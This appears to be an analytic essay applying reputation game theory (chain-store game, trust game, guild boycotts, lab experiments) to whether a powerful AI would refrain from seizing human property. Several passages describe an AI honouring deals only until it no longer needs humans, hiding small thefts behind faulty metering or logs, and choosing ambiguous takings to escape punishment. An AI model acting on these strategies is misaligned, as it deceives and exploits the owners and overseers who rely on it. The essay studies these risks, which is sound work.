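Kreps and Wilson's solution is unique only if entrants never take a fight as a sign of weakness. Otherwise, there are equilibria in which even a tough store shares the market, because fighting would lower its reputation. They dismiss these equilibria as not very sensible, which seems right for a price war. But a reputation still depends on observers agreeing about what an act reveals, as well as on their seeing it.

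Deterrence can survive even if an entrant knows that the store is ordinary. In an example from Milgrom and Roberts, a store faces two entrants. The first knows that fighting costs the store 0.2. The store thinks there is an even chance that the second knows this too. If the second doesn't know, a fight now will keep it away, which is worth 1 to the store. Fighting therefore brings the store 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 on average, so it would fight, and the first entrant stays out. Selten's argument requires everyone to know that the store is ordinary, to know that everyone else knows it, and so on without end.

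The players in Kreps and Wilson's model are perfectly rational, yet they still build reputations. In Selten's paradox, reasoning back from the last round leaves no room for reputation. An AI's greater intelligence would bring that paradox back only if it also removed all doubt about what the AI wants and what others know about it.

### Fixed rules, long horizons and patience

In Milgrom and Roberts's own model, the store definitely loses money by fighting in any single town, but entrants are unsure whether it is calculating or following a fixed rule, either always to fight or always to share. A store that follows either rule is a commitment type, one that acts the same way whatever the consequences. Milgrom and Roberts suggest several reasons why entrants might think the store is a commitment type. For example, it could have bound itself in advance, or it could be playing a larger game that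 the entrants can't see. It is also run by many people, whose combined decisions may not pursue a single goal.

Deterrence is possible because the store might always fight. The possibility that it always shares only encourages an early entrant to test it, and the store can rule out that possibility by fighting once.

In this model, stores also differ in how much a fight costs them, and entrants differ in what else they could do with their money. These differences remove the randomising from Kreps and Wilson's solution. A store fights if its cost is below a cut-off, and the cut-off falls as the last town approaches, because fewer entrants are left to deter. A fight near the end is therefore stronger evidence that the store's cost is low than a fight at the start, when almost any store would have fought.

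A longer horizon or a higher discount factor raises the cut-off. More kinds of store are then willing to fight, which makes entry less attractive. That makes fighting more profitable, so still more kinds of store are willing to do it. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that a reputation is worth more when its owner can use it more often and has to wait less between uses. An AI that expects to deal with a thousand suppliers over many years would have more reason to protect its reputation than one that will soon make its own chips.

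Patience has this simple effect because the store loses money defending its reputation only when an entrant challenges it, whereas an AI that leaves a data centre alone gives up the site's income every month.

Milgrom and Roberts also calculate a limit on how many entrants will challenge a store that always fights. Suppose an entrant gets 0 if the store fights, 1 if the store lets it in peacefully, and at least 0.75 if it stays out. If entrants initially think there is about a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store follows an always-fight rule, at most four will enter, however many towns there are. The limit is nine if the chance is one in a million and 14 if it is one in a billion.

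Milgrom and Roberts think the model fits some real cases. British and American government studies early in the 20th century found that shipping companies used "fighting ships" to undercut new rivals. When Procter & Gamble took its Folger's coffee into the eastern United States, it fought price wars with the established brand, Maxwell House. Milgrom and Roberts suggest that these price wars may have been central to Procter & Gamble's decision to stay out of New York City. Motive is hard to establish in such cases, as they admit about the shipping companies, since a firm may cut prices simply to win customers back.

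### What a patient player can count on

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved a more general result in 1989. They considered an endless game in which one long-lived player meets a new opponent in each period, and each opponent sees everything that happened before. Suppose that opponents give some probability, however small, to the long-lived player's being a commitment type that always takes a particular action. Then an ordinary player who is patient enough earns, on average, almost as much as if it really could bind itself to that action. In symbols,

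*V* ≥ δᵏ*u*\* + (1 − δᵏ)*u*ₘᵢₙ.

*V* is the ordinary player's average payoff per period, with later periods weighted by δ. *u*\* is what it would earn per period if everyone knew it was bound to the action, and *u*ₘᵢₙ is the worst payoff it could get in any period. *k* is the largest number of periods in which opponents can act as if they doubted that it would take the action. *k* depends on how likely they thought the commitment type was at the start, but not on δ, so as δ approaches 1, δᵏ also approaches 1 and the guaranteed payoff approaches *u*\*.

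Kreps and Wilson's article gives the reasoning behind *k* for the chain store. An entrant comes in only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most *b*. If the store does fight, its reputation rises by a factor of at least 1/*b*. That reputation is a probability and can't exceed 1, so the store can fight entrants only a limited number of times. With a starting reputation *p* of 1/10 and *b* at 1/2, it can fight at most three times.

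A store that always fights therefore has at most three bad periods, and an ordinary store can copy that strategy. If *a* is 2, the bound guarantees an average of at least 1.19 per period at δ = 0.9 and 1.91 at δ = 0.99, out of a maximum of 2. At δ = 0.5 it guarantees only −0.63, which is useless because the store can get at least 0 by sharing every time.

Unlike the folk theorem, Fudenberg and Levine's result rules out poor outcomes for the patient player in every equilibrium, so a patient store that entrants suspect of being tough can't end up sharing its markets forever. But the guarantee covers only the long-lived player. In the chain-store game, it leaves entrants worse off, as well as shoppers who would have liked a second shop.

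### When reputations fade or fail

Entrants in these models see exactly what the store did. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that if observers see only imperfect signs of a player's actions, some reputations can help for a time but can't last. The result covers reputations for actions that an ordinary player would want to drop in a single encounter, even if its opponent expected them and gave the best reply. It doesn't cover fighting in the chain-store game, because an entrant who expects a fight stays out, so the store loses nothing by being ready to fight.

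Cripps and colleagues give an example that can be read as a firm choosing between high and low effort while each new customer chooses between a large and a small order. The firm earns 2 from high effort and a large order, and 3 from low effort and a large order. If customers expect low effort, they place small orders, and the firm makes low effort and earns 1. Customers never see the effort, only whether the result is good or bad. Suppose 90% of results are good after high effort and 10% after low effort. If customers know the firm is ordinary, it can average at most 1.875, because even a firm that makes high effort sometimes gets a bad result and loses orders. If they think it might be a firm that always makes high effort, a patient enough ordinary firm can average as close to 2 as it likes.

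This advantage doesn't last. Once customers are nearly convinced that the firm always makes an effort, they attribute a single bad result to chance. The firm therefore slacks now and then, because it loses almost nothing by doing so. Customers can't detect any single lapse, but over a long enough period bad results become too common for a firm that always makes an effort, and customers eventually learn that the firm is ordinary.

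An AI that rents computing time could similarly use a little more than it pays for and let the owner blame faulty metering. Its good reputation would protect it from suspicion each time, but over the years the pattern would reveal what it was doing.

Cripps and colleagues explain that their result is consistent with the payoff bound. The bound concerns average payoffs measured from the start of the game, and a sufficiently patient player can do well for so long that eventually losing its reputation hardly affects the average. Their result concerns play in the distant future, with the player's patience held fixed. Owners who deal with the player late in the game therefore get less protection than those who deal with it early.

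Reputations can last if observers keep getting new reasons for doubt. Cripps and colleagues point to models in which the long-lived player's type can change over time, so observers never become certain of it. An AI whose developers keep retraining it might fit such a model. Its customers would have to keep asking whether the latest version still behaves like the earlier ones, so each version would have a reason to show that it does.

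Another weakness concerns where the tough type comes from. Milgrom and Roberts had suggested that a store might have bound itself to fight. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, asked whether a rational store would choose to do so. In their model, a tough store is one that can commit itself at the outset to a plan for every town. Entrants receive a report of the plan, and the report has a small chance of being wrong. Even this small chance of error brings back Selten's paradox, in which every entrant comes in and no store ever fights.

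Entrants work out for themselves which plan a tough store would choose, and they assume that any report of a different plan is wrong. A tough store could therefore switch to a softer plan without changing anyone's expectations, and it will do so wherever fighting is unprofitable.

In the last town where the tough store plans to fight, the plan is worthwhile only if it keeps that town's entrant out, because all later entrants will come in anyway. An ordinary store would have copied the tough one in every earlier town, so the entrant has learned nothing about which kind it faces. Adolph and Wolfstetter assume that the entrant's initial suspicion that the store is tough is too weak to keep it out, so the store would do better not to fight there. The same reasoning applies to any town that might be the last one with a fight, so the tough store plans no fights at all.

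Adolph and Wolfstetter allow only plans in which the decision to fight is not random. They acknowledge that commitments to fight at random might keep some value, as they do in one equilibrium of a related model. Their argument also applies only to a commitment that the store chooses because it expects to profit. A store that simply likes fighting makes no such choice, so Kreps and Wilson's solution still holds for it. If the same is true of AIs, a disposition from training could support a reputation that a policy adopted for advantage could not.

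### What happens in the laboratory

*On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* (Jung, Kagel and Levin, 1994) reports experiments in which people played the chain-store game for money. One participant played the monopolist for eight periods, against a different entrant each time. Ordinary monopolists fought early entrants very often, as Selten's intuition suggested, even in sessions where the experimenters had included no tough monopolists. This suggests that participants had doubts of their own about what the others would do. But the results contradicted several of Kreps and Wilson's more detailed predictions.

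Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, used the same payoffs with students at Princeton, but had some defenders face four entrants and others eight. Entrants knew that one defender in three was tough, and they could see how their current defender had responded to earlier challenges. An ordinary defender earned 300 points if the entrant stayed out, 160 if it gave way and 70 if it fought. Everyone played the whole sequence four times.

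The theory predicts for this game that, with eight entrants, the first three will stay out and an ordinary defender would be certain to fight any of them that came in. About 36% of later entrants should challenge a defender who has never backed down. With four entrants, that rate should apply from the start. Fighting lowers the defender's payoff by 90 points and deterring an entrant raises it by 140, so an undecided entrant should stay out with probability 90/140, or about 64%, and enter the other 36% of the time.

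The students behaved differently. More than 80% of the first entrants in the four-entrant game came in, as did most in the eight-entrant game, and most ordinary defenders gave way to them. Defenders who faced eight entrants fought the first one less often than those who faced four, although they had more to gain from a reputation. Near the end, many defenders kept fighting when it was no longer profitable. Tingley and Walter report a similar result from Jung and colleagues' experiment, in which half of the inexperienced ordinary defenders who had not yet given way fought in the second-to-last period.

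Defenders could still deter entry by building a reputation for fighting. Entrants were significantly more likely to challenge a defender who had backed down before, and from about the third period, defenders who had never backed down deterred many entrants. Defenders who fought the first entrant earned less in that period and more afterwards. In a separate version with only one encounter, ordinary defenders fought only 8% of the time, so most of the fighting in the longer games was probably not due to a taste for fighting.

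Nearly half of the defenders never tried to build a reputation. Several explained afterwards that they gave way every time because 160 points is more than 70. Other defenders seemed to enjoy looking strong. Tingley and Walter suggest that the first entrants may have challenged because they expected some defenders to play badly. They also suggest that entrants may have felt the payoffs were unfair, since an entrant who stayed out got 95 points while the defender got 300.

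These results support the claim that people infer future behaviour from past behaviour and act on it, but give much less support to the claim that a longer horizon strengthens a reputation, at least between four and eight rounds. Defenders had to say what they would do before they knew whether anyone had challenged them. This may have affected their choices, though Tingley and Walter found almost no difference when they checked in the single-encounter version.

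In Kreps and Wilson's basic model, it makes no difference whether a store faces 20 rivals once each or the same rival 20 times. But in the experiments in *Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building*, a rival who stayed for the whole game challenged significantly more often. Such a rival can use what it learns in later rounds, whereas a one-time rival takes the risk of challenging for information that helps only others. A large supplier that deals with an AI every month would thus have more reason to test its good behaviour than a customer who meets it once.

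All these games leave out most of what a real firm can do. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) argue that Jung and colleagues' design gives players so few choices that it is severely limited in what it can show about real markets. The students could see on a screen whether a rival was fighting, whereas a real competitor has to infer this from prices and rumours.

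## When does reputation reward restraint, and when does it reward ruthlessness?

The chain store builds its reputation by hurting weaker firms. This is a problem for anyone who hopes reputation will restrain a powerful AI, because the store starts price wars precisely when others are watching. Milgrom and Roberts suggest that IBM had a similar motive when it responded aggressively to companies selling add-on equipment for its computers. It seems to have worried that going easy on them would invite more competitors.

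### What the observers can do

A reputation is useful to a strong party if it makes others do what the strong party wants. The chain store benefits from being feared because it wants entrants to stay away. Fear would hurt an AI that wants to buy computing time, because it would stop owners from bringing their machines within the AI's reach.

Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, identify the strong party's most useful reputation by finding its Stackelberg action, the best action it could choose if it had to commit publicly before anyone else moved. A chain store committed to fighting entrants keeps them out and earns its full monopoly profit, while one committed to sharing the market earns nothing, so its Stackelberg action is to fight. A firm committed to high effort gets large orders, so its Stackelberg action is high effort. Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee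 for patient players covers both cases, so the most profitable reputation may be a ruthless one.

Whether reputation rewards an AI for respecting property depends largely on how many owners can keep their property out of its reach. Suppose an AI known for honesty earns 1 per period from each owner, while an AI known for taking earns 2 from each owner who can't withdraw their property and nothing from the rest. A reputation for honesty then earns more only if more than half of the owners can withdraw.

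When an AI demands a share of the harvest, a landowner who can't move the land can only pay or resist. The AI may lose more by punishing one who resists than the harvest is worth, but the punishment frightens other landowners into paying. This is the chain-store game again, with resistance in place of entry.

### The argument at Melos

In 416 BC, during a war with Sparta, Athens sent 38 ships and more than 3,000 soldiers to the island of Melos. The Melians were Spartan colonists who had stayed neutral until Athens plundered their land. Thucydides, in *The Peloponnesian War*, describes the talks before the attack. The Athenians wanted Melos to become an ally and pay tribute. They refused to discuss whether this was just, since "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must." The Melians therefore had to argue that sparing them was in Athens's interest.

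The Melians said that if Athens attacked them, every other neutral state would expect to be next, so Athens would make enemies of states that had never thought of fighting it. The Athenians said their subjects believed that any state that stayed free did so because it was strong, and that Athens left such states alone out of fear. They argued that friendship with Melos would therefore harm Athens more than Melos's hatred, because it would look like weakness.

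Both sides assumed that third parties would learn from what happened, but the Melians were thinking of neutral states and the Athenians of their own subjects. Neutral states could arm themselves or join Sparta, and restraint would give them less reason to do so. Athens's subjects could only obey or revolt, and harshness might keep them obedient. The Athenians replied that neutrals on the mainland felt too secure to take precautions any time soon, and that the real danger came from independent islanders and resentful subjects.

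The Athenian argument works only if observers are unsure how strong Athens is. If everyone knows that an AI could easily seize a data centre, nobody will think it holds back out of weakness. Observers might still conclude that it dislikes conflict and become more willing to refuse its demands.

Athens offered to let the Melians keep their land if they paid tribute, so it wanted a reputation for treating others moderately if they submitted and harshly if they refused. An AI with a similar reputation might let most owners keep what they have but take a share of what they produce.

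The Melians also hoped that Sparta would save them to protect its reputation, since it would lose its friends' confidence if it abandoned a colony. The Athenians replied that Sparta looked at the odds before helping anyone and wouldn't cross a sea that Athens controlled. In Thucydides's account, Sparta never came to their rescue. The Melians surrendered after a siege, and the Athenians killed the men, enslaved the women and children, and sent 500 colonists of their own. Thucydides composed such speeches at least partly himself, so they are weak evidence of what the envoys thought. The fall of Melos also doesn't show that the Athenians were right about their subjects.

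### A game in which restraint pays

With only a few changes, the chain-store game rewards restraint. Suppose 20 owners decide in turn whether to invest in something a strong party could seize, such as a data centre. After each investment, the strong party either leaves it with the owner or takes it, and everyone sees which.

| What happens | Owner gets | Self-interested strong party gets |
|---|---|---|
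| The owner doesn't invest | 0 | 0 |
| The owner invests and the strong party honours it | 1 | 1 |
| The owner invests and the strong party takes it | −1 | 2 |

With these payoffs, an owner invests only if the chance that the strong party will honour the investment is at least 1/2. Owners initially think there is a 1/10 chance that the strong party is reliable, meaning that it always honours investments. Otherwise it is self-interested and has the payoffs in the table. In this game, the strong party can build a reputation for being reliable rather than tough.

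A self-interested party will certainly take the last owner's investment, so the last owner will invest only if the party's reputation is at least 1/2. The second-last owner can accept a lower reputation, because a self-interested party may honour that investment to persuade the last owner to invest. The required reputation halves with each step back, to 1/4 with two owners left, 1/8 with three and 1/16 with four.

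With five owners left, a self-interested party is certain to honour the investment. Its reputation stays at 1/10, which is enough for the next owner, who needs only 1/16. With four left, the next owner needs 1/8, so a self-interested party randomises, for the same reasons as the ordinary chain store. It honours with probability 7/9, and honouring raises its reputation from 1/10 to exactly 1/8.

| Owners left | Reputation so far | Chance that the owner invests | Chance that an investment is honoured | Chance that a self-interested party takes |
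|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.8 | 2/9 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 4/7 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The table assumes that every earlier owner invested and that the strong party honoured every investment. The last three owners invest half the time because that leaves a self-interested strong party indifferent between taking and honouring. It can take the investment, which brings it 2 and ends all trust, or honour it for 1 now and a one-in-two chance of 2 from the next owner. If one of these owners refuses, the strong party has no chance to raise its reputation, so every later owner refuses too.

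A self-interested party earns 18 on average from the 20 owners, of which 16 comes from honouring the first 16 investments and 2 from the last four owners. If owners knew it was self-interested, none would invest and it would earn nothing.

The strong party also has to be patient enough for honouring to be worthwhile. Its discount factor δ must be at least 1 minus the ratio of the payoff from honouring to the payoff from taking. This threshold is 1/2 here, but it would be 0.9 if taking brought 10 instead of 2. A less patient party would take the first investment it was offered. The formula applies only if taking brings a single gain, not if the seized data centre keeps earning money.

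### Borrowers who repay until it is nearly over

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, had people play a game like this for money. One borrower faced eight lenders in turn, and each lender decided whether to make a loan. The experimenters set the payoffs so that some borrowers would earn more by repaying and the rest would earn more by defaulting. Lenders knew how common each kind was, but not which kind they faced.

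Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, gives the payoffs for the sessions in which a third of the borrowers preferred to repay. A lender earned 40 if the borrower repaid, lost 100 if the borrower defaulted, and earned 10 by not lending. An ordinary borrower got 60 from repaying, 150 from defaulting, and 10 without a loan. A lender should therefore lend only if the chance of repayment is at least 11/14, or about 79%. The reasoning of the trust game implies that an ordinary borrower will repay the first three loans for certain and may default from the fourth onwards.

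After many repetitions, the players behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Ordinary borrowers usually repaid early in the game and defaulted more often as the end approached. But they repaid more often and for longer than predicted, and lenders occasionally lent to someone who had already defaulted.

Camerer and Weigelt could explain the extra repayment by assuming lenders believed that about 17% of the ordinary borrowers would repay anyway. They called this belief a "homemade" prior because the players brought it to the experiment. In the sessions described above, it would raise a borrower's starting reputation from 33% to 44% and delay the first possible default by one loan. They found nearly the same figure in sessions where only a tenth of borrowers preferred to repay, and in sessions where the experimenters gave no borrower that preference.

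The estimates agree closely, but Schmidt points out that each uses data from only one of the eight periods. When he fitted several models to all the data, including data from a later experiment, the adjustment they needed varied in size between designs.

Ochs and Neral (1992) ran that later experiment, reported in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*. They got similar results to Camerer and Weigelt with the same payoffs, and then reduced what borrowers gained by defaulting. The theory predicts that borrowers should then behave as before, while lenders should lend less often, even though default has become less tempting. Lenders near the end should lend just often enough to keep the borrower indifferent between repaying and defaulting, and a borrower with less to gain from defaulting needs less prospect of another loan. Both predictions failed, and homemade priors couldn't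 explain why.

The experiments support the broad pattern of good conduct followed by late breach, but not the exact probabilities. People may also reach this pattern by a different process from the one equilibrium models assume. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2019) tests a model in which short-term players learn from experience. Some long-term players realise this and teach them what to expect, while others are always honest or always aggressive. The model fitted 25,000 observations from 28 experimental sessions modestly better than an equilibrium model did. If owners learn mainly from experience, they could be badly surprised when a party that has never taken anything from them does so.

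### What a good record says about an AI

After 16 honoured investments in the trust game, owners still think there is only a 1/10 chance that the strong party is reliable, because a self-interested party would have honoured them too. Similarly, if an AI left every data centre alone for ten years while it still needed the owners, they would not learn whether it was reliable. Its record would be good evidence that it will pay next month's bill, but very little evidence of what it will do once it no longer needs anyone.

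Real owners would learn a little more than this, because they start out unsure how patient or capable the AI is. A good record makes it less likely that the AI is reckless or shortsighted. But it doesn't rule out a patient opportunist, which is the most dangerous kind of AI to trust at the end.

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that humans can still shut down. It offers to use a large part of the universe's resources to benefit humanity later if humans let it become superintelligent. They argue that even if the AI could bind itself to keep this promise, humans would have no good reason to accept, because they couldn't tell an AI that had bound itself from one that was lying or mistaken about itself.

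Yudkowsky and Soares compare making a deal with a powerful AI to buying a used car for $8,000. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing, so the buyer needs to be at least 80% sure that the car works. The seller's assurances don't help, because a dishonest seller would give the same ones. Some sellers may be honest with mechanics and cheat everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI would be most like these sellers, keeping its deals only with parties that can tell whether it will.

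They also doubt that AIs will value keeping promises for its own sake. They argue that humans evolved a general dislike of cheating because natural selection couldn't easily produce people who kept promises only when their reputation was at stake. Training an AI is a different process and is unlikely to produce the same dislike. If they are right, owners should start with much less trust in an AI than Camerer and Weigelt's lenders had in other people.

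But very little trust is enough for a long period of restraint, just as a slight doubt was enough for the chain store. If owners in the trust game believed there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that the strong party was reliable, a self-interested party would be certain to honour investments until only ten owners remained. Doubts about whether an AI is reliable therefore make it breach sooner, but it still has an incentive to behave well until then.

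The AI may also change as it becomes more capable, which the trust game doesn't allow for. Yudkowsky and Soares expect some weaker AIs to keep deals sincerely, but they think of the later, smarter version as a different person whom the earlier promise might not bind. Owners could then judge the current AI correctly and still lose their property to the later version.

### What could tell the two kinds apart?

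Owners could learn more from an AI's conduct if they made taking worth more to it than its reputation. With 20 owners left in the trust game, a self-interested party that honours the first investment can expect 18 in total. To tempt it, the owner would have to let it take more than 18, at least nine times the usual amount. If the AI honoured that investment, owners could be confident that it was reliable. But at the starting reputation of 1/10, the owner who ran the test would have a nine in ten chance of losing the investment.

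A simpler test is to give the AI a chance to take something when it seems that nobody will find out, but the AI has to believe that nobody will. In the same game, a self-interested party would still honour the first investment if it thought there was more than a 6% chance that owners would learn of a theft. It would be harder to keep a more capable AI's suspicion below that level.

An AI's conduct just before its permanent retirement could be more informative. If the AI knows that its owners will shut it down tomorrow, and nothing it cares about depends on what they think of it, it has no reputation left to protect, so good behaviour would be evidence of reliability. But an AI that cares about its successors might behave well for their sake, and a successor with different goals might not behave the same way.

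A single bad act may also be hard to interpret. Schmidt's thesis develops a version of the lending game in which players believe that any action may go wrong by accident. Suppose a borrower who means to repay accidentally defaults 5% of the time. Lenders who were 99% sure the borrower was reliable would still be 84% sure after one default, which is enough for the last lender to make another loan. A borrower with a very good reputation can therefore default once on purpose and keep its credit.

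Yudkowsky and Soares think that humans would have to look inside a young AI and work out how it would make decisions once it became superintelligent. If people could do this and released only AIs that would keep their promises, even a self-interested AI would have reason to become one that keeps its promises. Yudkowsky and Soares see no prospect of humans managing this soon. The AI could offer tools for this, but humans would have to know whether the tools worked, and an AI clever enough to build them might also be able to build in a flaw. Two superintelligent AIs might be able to inspect each other in this way, but that wouldn't help humans do it.

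### Does a distant or unknown end help?

In the trust game, a self-interested party stops honouring investments later when there are more owners. It honours the first 16 investments if there are 20 owners, and the first 96 if there are 100. The last four owners face the same risk in both cases.

Reputation can encourage more restraint when nobody knows which round will be the last, because the strong party then can't plan for it. Suppose each round has a 5% chance of being the last. A patient enough party could then honour every investment, even if owners were certain that it was self-interested. But if the strong party can tell when the last round has come and owners can't, it will honour every investment until then and take the last one. Each owner still has a 95% chance of being honoured, so investing makes sense unless the owner would lose more than 19 times as much from a taking as it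 would gain from an honoured investment.

An AI might well recognise the last round before humans do. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that most real dealings have no fixed last round, but they point out that the end is sometimes obvious, as when one side becomes strong enough to betray the other without fear of retaliation. The deal they describe would create that situation, because humans who let the AI become superintelligent could no longer respond if it broke its word. A random end date elsewhere in their dealings with it therefore wouldn't protect them.

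Humans could hand over power in small steps and stop at the first breach. This gives a self-interested AI a reason to behave well at each step, as long as people could still take back or withhold something it wants. But one step will make the AI strong enough that it no longer needs them, and it may know which step that is before they do.

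## Who has to be watching, and what must they do?

In the trust game, every owner sees every taking and stops investing as soon as one happens, but real owners may do neither. For an AI to lose more than its trade with the victim, other people have to learn what it did, agree that it was a breach, be able to make the AI worse off, and find it worthwhile to do so. If any of these four conditions fails, observers give the AI little reason to hold back.

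### Learning of the taking

In theory, patient people can sometimes keep one another honest with almost no information. Kandori showed this for a community of strangers in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992). In each period, the players meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. They see only what happens in their own pairings and don't know whom they are facing. Each player cooperates until a partner cheats them, and from then on cheats everybody. Cheating therefore spreads through the community until it comes back to the person who started it, which deters patient players from cheating first.

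Victims might not spread the infection. Someone who meets a cheat in the first round knows that nearly everyone else is still cooperating, and may do better by carrying on as if nothing had happened. As Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16*, Kandori's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that anyone who cooperates with a cheat suffers a large loss. For any community size and any gain from cheating, the strategy is an equilibrium with credible punishments if that loss is large enough and the players are patient enough. But in a large community the loss has to be implausibly large, and a single breach ends all cooperation.

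Pei also describes a 1994 result by the economist Glenn Ellison, who softened the punishment. After each round, the players may forgive past defections and start afresh, depending on a random draw that everyone can see. Victims then have less reason to try to stop defection from spreading, because the spread may soon end anyway. With this change, sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation whatever the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma.

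Relying on this kind of enforcement against an AI would be a mistake. A company that loses its data centre gains nothing by cheating its other customers, and Pei notes that simple contagion fails in such games between buyers and sellers. Contagion is also fragile in large groups. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) reports a theorem he proved with Takuo Sugaya. They assume that each player has a small, fixed chance of being someone who always cheats. If the community is anonymous and large enough, nearly everyone then cheats nearly all the time in every equilibrium, however patient they are. One more act of cheating hardly changes what a large population sees, so it brings hardly any penalty. Letting players recognise one another doesn't help if each pair rarely meets.

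Cooperation can return if people learn about dealings they had no part in. In Wolitzky and Sugaya's model, it can be enough for partners to gossip, telling each other what they think of everyone else. Kandori also proved that a community can reach any mutually beneficial outcome if everyone carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community revises the labels systematically. Suppliers therefore need only a reliable record of an AI's current standing, not its full history. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) similarly argues that medieval commercial judges let reputation work in communities too large for every trader to know how all the others had behaved.

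Such records can fail. Wolitzky points out that a trader with bad ratings in an online marketplace can usually leave and come back under a new name. One remedy is to give all newcomers poor terms at first, so that changing names puts a trader at a disadvantage. An AI that can copy itself or trade through newly formed companies could change names more easily than an eBay seller.

Records also depend on victims speaking up. When buyers and sellers on eBay rated each other, sellers often answered a bad rating with one of their own, which gave buyers a reason to keep quiet, and in 2008 eBay moved to rating only the sellers. A company that will need the same AI next month might likewise keep quiet about a theft. If the AI controls the logs, the company might never notice a small theft, though the seizure of a whole data centre would be hard to hide.

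### Agreeing that it was a breach

Suppose everyone knows that an AI has locked a company out of its data centre. The AI says it was allowed to do this because the company had broken their contract. If half the suppliers believe the AI, only the other half will consider a boycott, and some of them will hesitate because they don't expect enough others to join.

Hadfield and Weingast argue in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) that ordinary people can enforce rules without a central authority by refusing to cooperate with offenders or damaging their reputations. But people need a shared way of deciding which acts deserve punishment. An institution that announces what counts as a breach can provide one, even if it has no police.

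Greif describes several such arrangements among medieval merchants in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, a book chapter on merchant guilds. In 1261, wool buyers from five towns, including Ghent and Ypres, agreed not to trade with anyone in England who cheated one of them and refused to make amends. Each town was to have one man to judge the complaints. A century later, after a long dispute with the city of Bruges, German merchants had their privileges written down in enough detail to prevent one-sided readings.

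Bowen, Kreps and Skrzypacz (2013), in *Rules With Discretion and Local Information*, study cases where the wider community can't check the facts behind a decision. The community may have to insist on simple rules that anyone can verify, even though exceptions would sometimes be sensible. "Never lock an owner out" is easier to enforce than "never lock an owner out without good reason". The simple rule would forbid an AI from taking over a data centre to put out a fire, but observers could tell when the AI had broken it.

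However, an AI could get hold of what people own without locking anyone out. It could buy the only local power supply and raise the price until the company sold, persuade an elderly owner to accept too little, or lobby for a law that transferred the site. People already disagree about whether these methods count as taking when humans use them, so an AI that wanted to avoid punishment would have good reason to prefer them.

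### Being able to impose a loss

In *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) explain when a boycott hurts by asking how medieval rulers could convince foreign merchants that their goods would be safe. The merchants could rarely fight back, because castles favoured the defender and the ports were far from home, so their main way to punish a ruler was to stop coming to trade.

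In their model, which Greif sets out again in his chapter, *x* merchants visit a city each year and the total value of their trade is *f*(*x*). This value rises with the number of merchants up to an efficient level, *x*\*, and then falls. The ruler collects a toll τ on each unit of trade and spends *c* on protecting it, so he keeps (τ − *c*)*f*(*x*). He can also withhold protection from some merchants, which saves him *c* on each unit of their trade. This saving can represent what he would gain by robbing them.

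Suppose that only the victims stay away afterwards. If the ruler cheats a small fraction ε of the merchants, he gains ε*cf*(*x*) now and loses future tolls worth about

ε × δ/(1 − δ) × (τ − *c*) × *xf*′(*x*),

where *f*′(*x*) is what one more merchant adds to total trade. At *x*\* this is zero, because trade is at its peak. The ruler therefore loses almost nothing when a few merchants leave, since the city does just as well without them. Greif and colleagues prove that no equilibrium can then combine the efficient level of trade with honest treatment, however patient the ruler is.

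Suppose, for example, that trade with *x* merchants is *f*(*x*) = 200*x* − *x*², which peaks at 10,000 with 100 merchants. The toll is 10%, protection costs 5%, and δ is 0.9. The ruler saves 5 by cheating one merchant, which is 5% of that merchant's trade of 100.

| Who stays away for good | Ruler's gain now | Present value of lost net tolls |
|---|---|---|
| The victim | 5 | 0.45 |
| The victim and two friends | 5 | 4.05 |
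| All 100 merchants | 5 | 4,500 |

The second row is an uncoordinated boycott, in which only the victim's circle hears of the cheating. Greif and colleagues prove that this also fails if the number who hear is at most a fixed multiple, however large, of the number cheated. The proof treats each merchant as a negligible part of the trade, so such a boycott can still work in a small community. In the example, four merchants staying away would be enough to deter the ruler. With 10,000 merchants who each traded as much, it would take 34.

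A guild adds an announcement that every merchant hears. In the model, it discovers the cheating and declares an embargo with a probability at least equal to the fraction of merchants cheated. The ruler then has reason to treat everyone honestly, even at the efficient level of trade, if

*c* ≤ (τ − *c*) × δ/(1 − δ).

This condition compares the ruler's gain from cheating an average merchant with the value of that merchant's future tolls, so it no longer matters that the last merchant adds nothing. In the example, 5% is well below 45%. Even if the guild noticed only one time in a hundred when a single merchant was cheated, the ruler would lose 45 on average to gain 5.

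An AI that rents from thousands of data centres would lose little if one company it had robbed stopped dealing with it, even if a few friendly companies did the same.

Even a complete boycott works only if the strong party needs what the boycotters sell. In 1284, after Norwegians plundered a German ship, German towns stopped sending Norway grain, flour, vegetables and beer. According to a chronicler whom Greif quotes, the resulting famine forced the Norwegians to make amends. But if an AI runs a country's hospitals, payments and power grid, people who refuse to deal with it may suffer long before it does. They could preserve their ability to refuse by keeping trained staff and other suppliers, but they would have to pay for these even in years when nothing went wrong. Other AIs might be able to do more, if they cared about a breach against humans.

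### Finding it worthwhile

Merchants in the guild model obey an embargo because they expect the ruler to cheat anyone who breaks it. Greif doubts that he would, since a ruler whose trade has collapsed wants merchants to come back, and each one who does is now valuable enough for him to treat well. In the example, 94 merchants could safely return, each protected only by the threat to leave if cheated. The embargo would then cost the ruler only 16.2 in lost tolls, less than the 20 he would gain by cheating four merchants at once.

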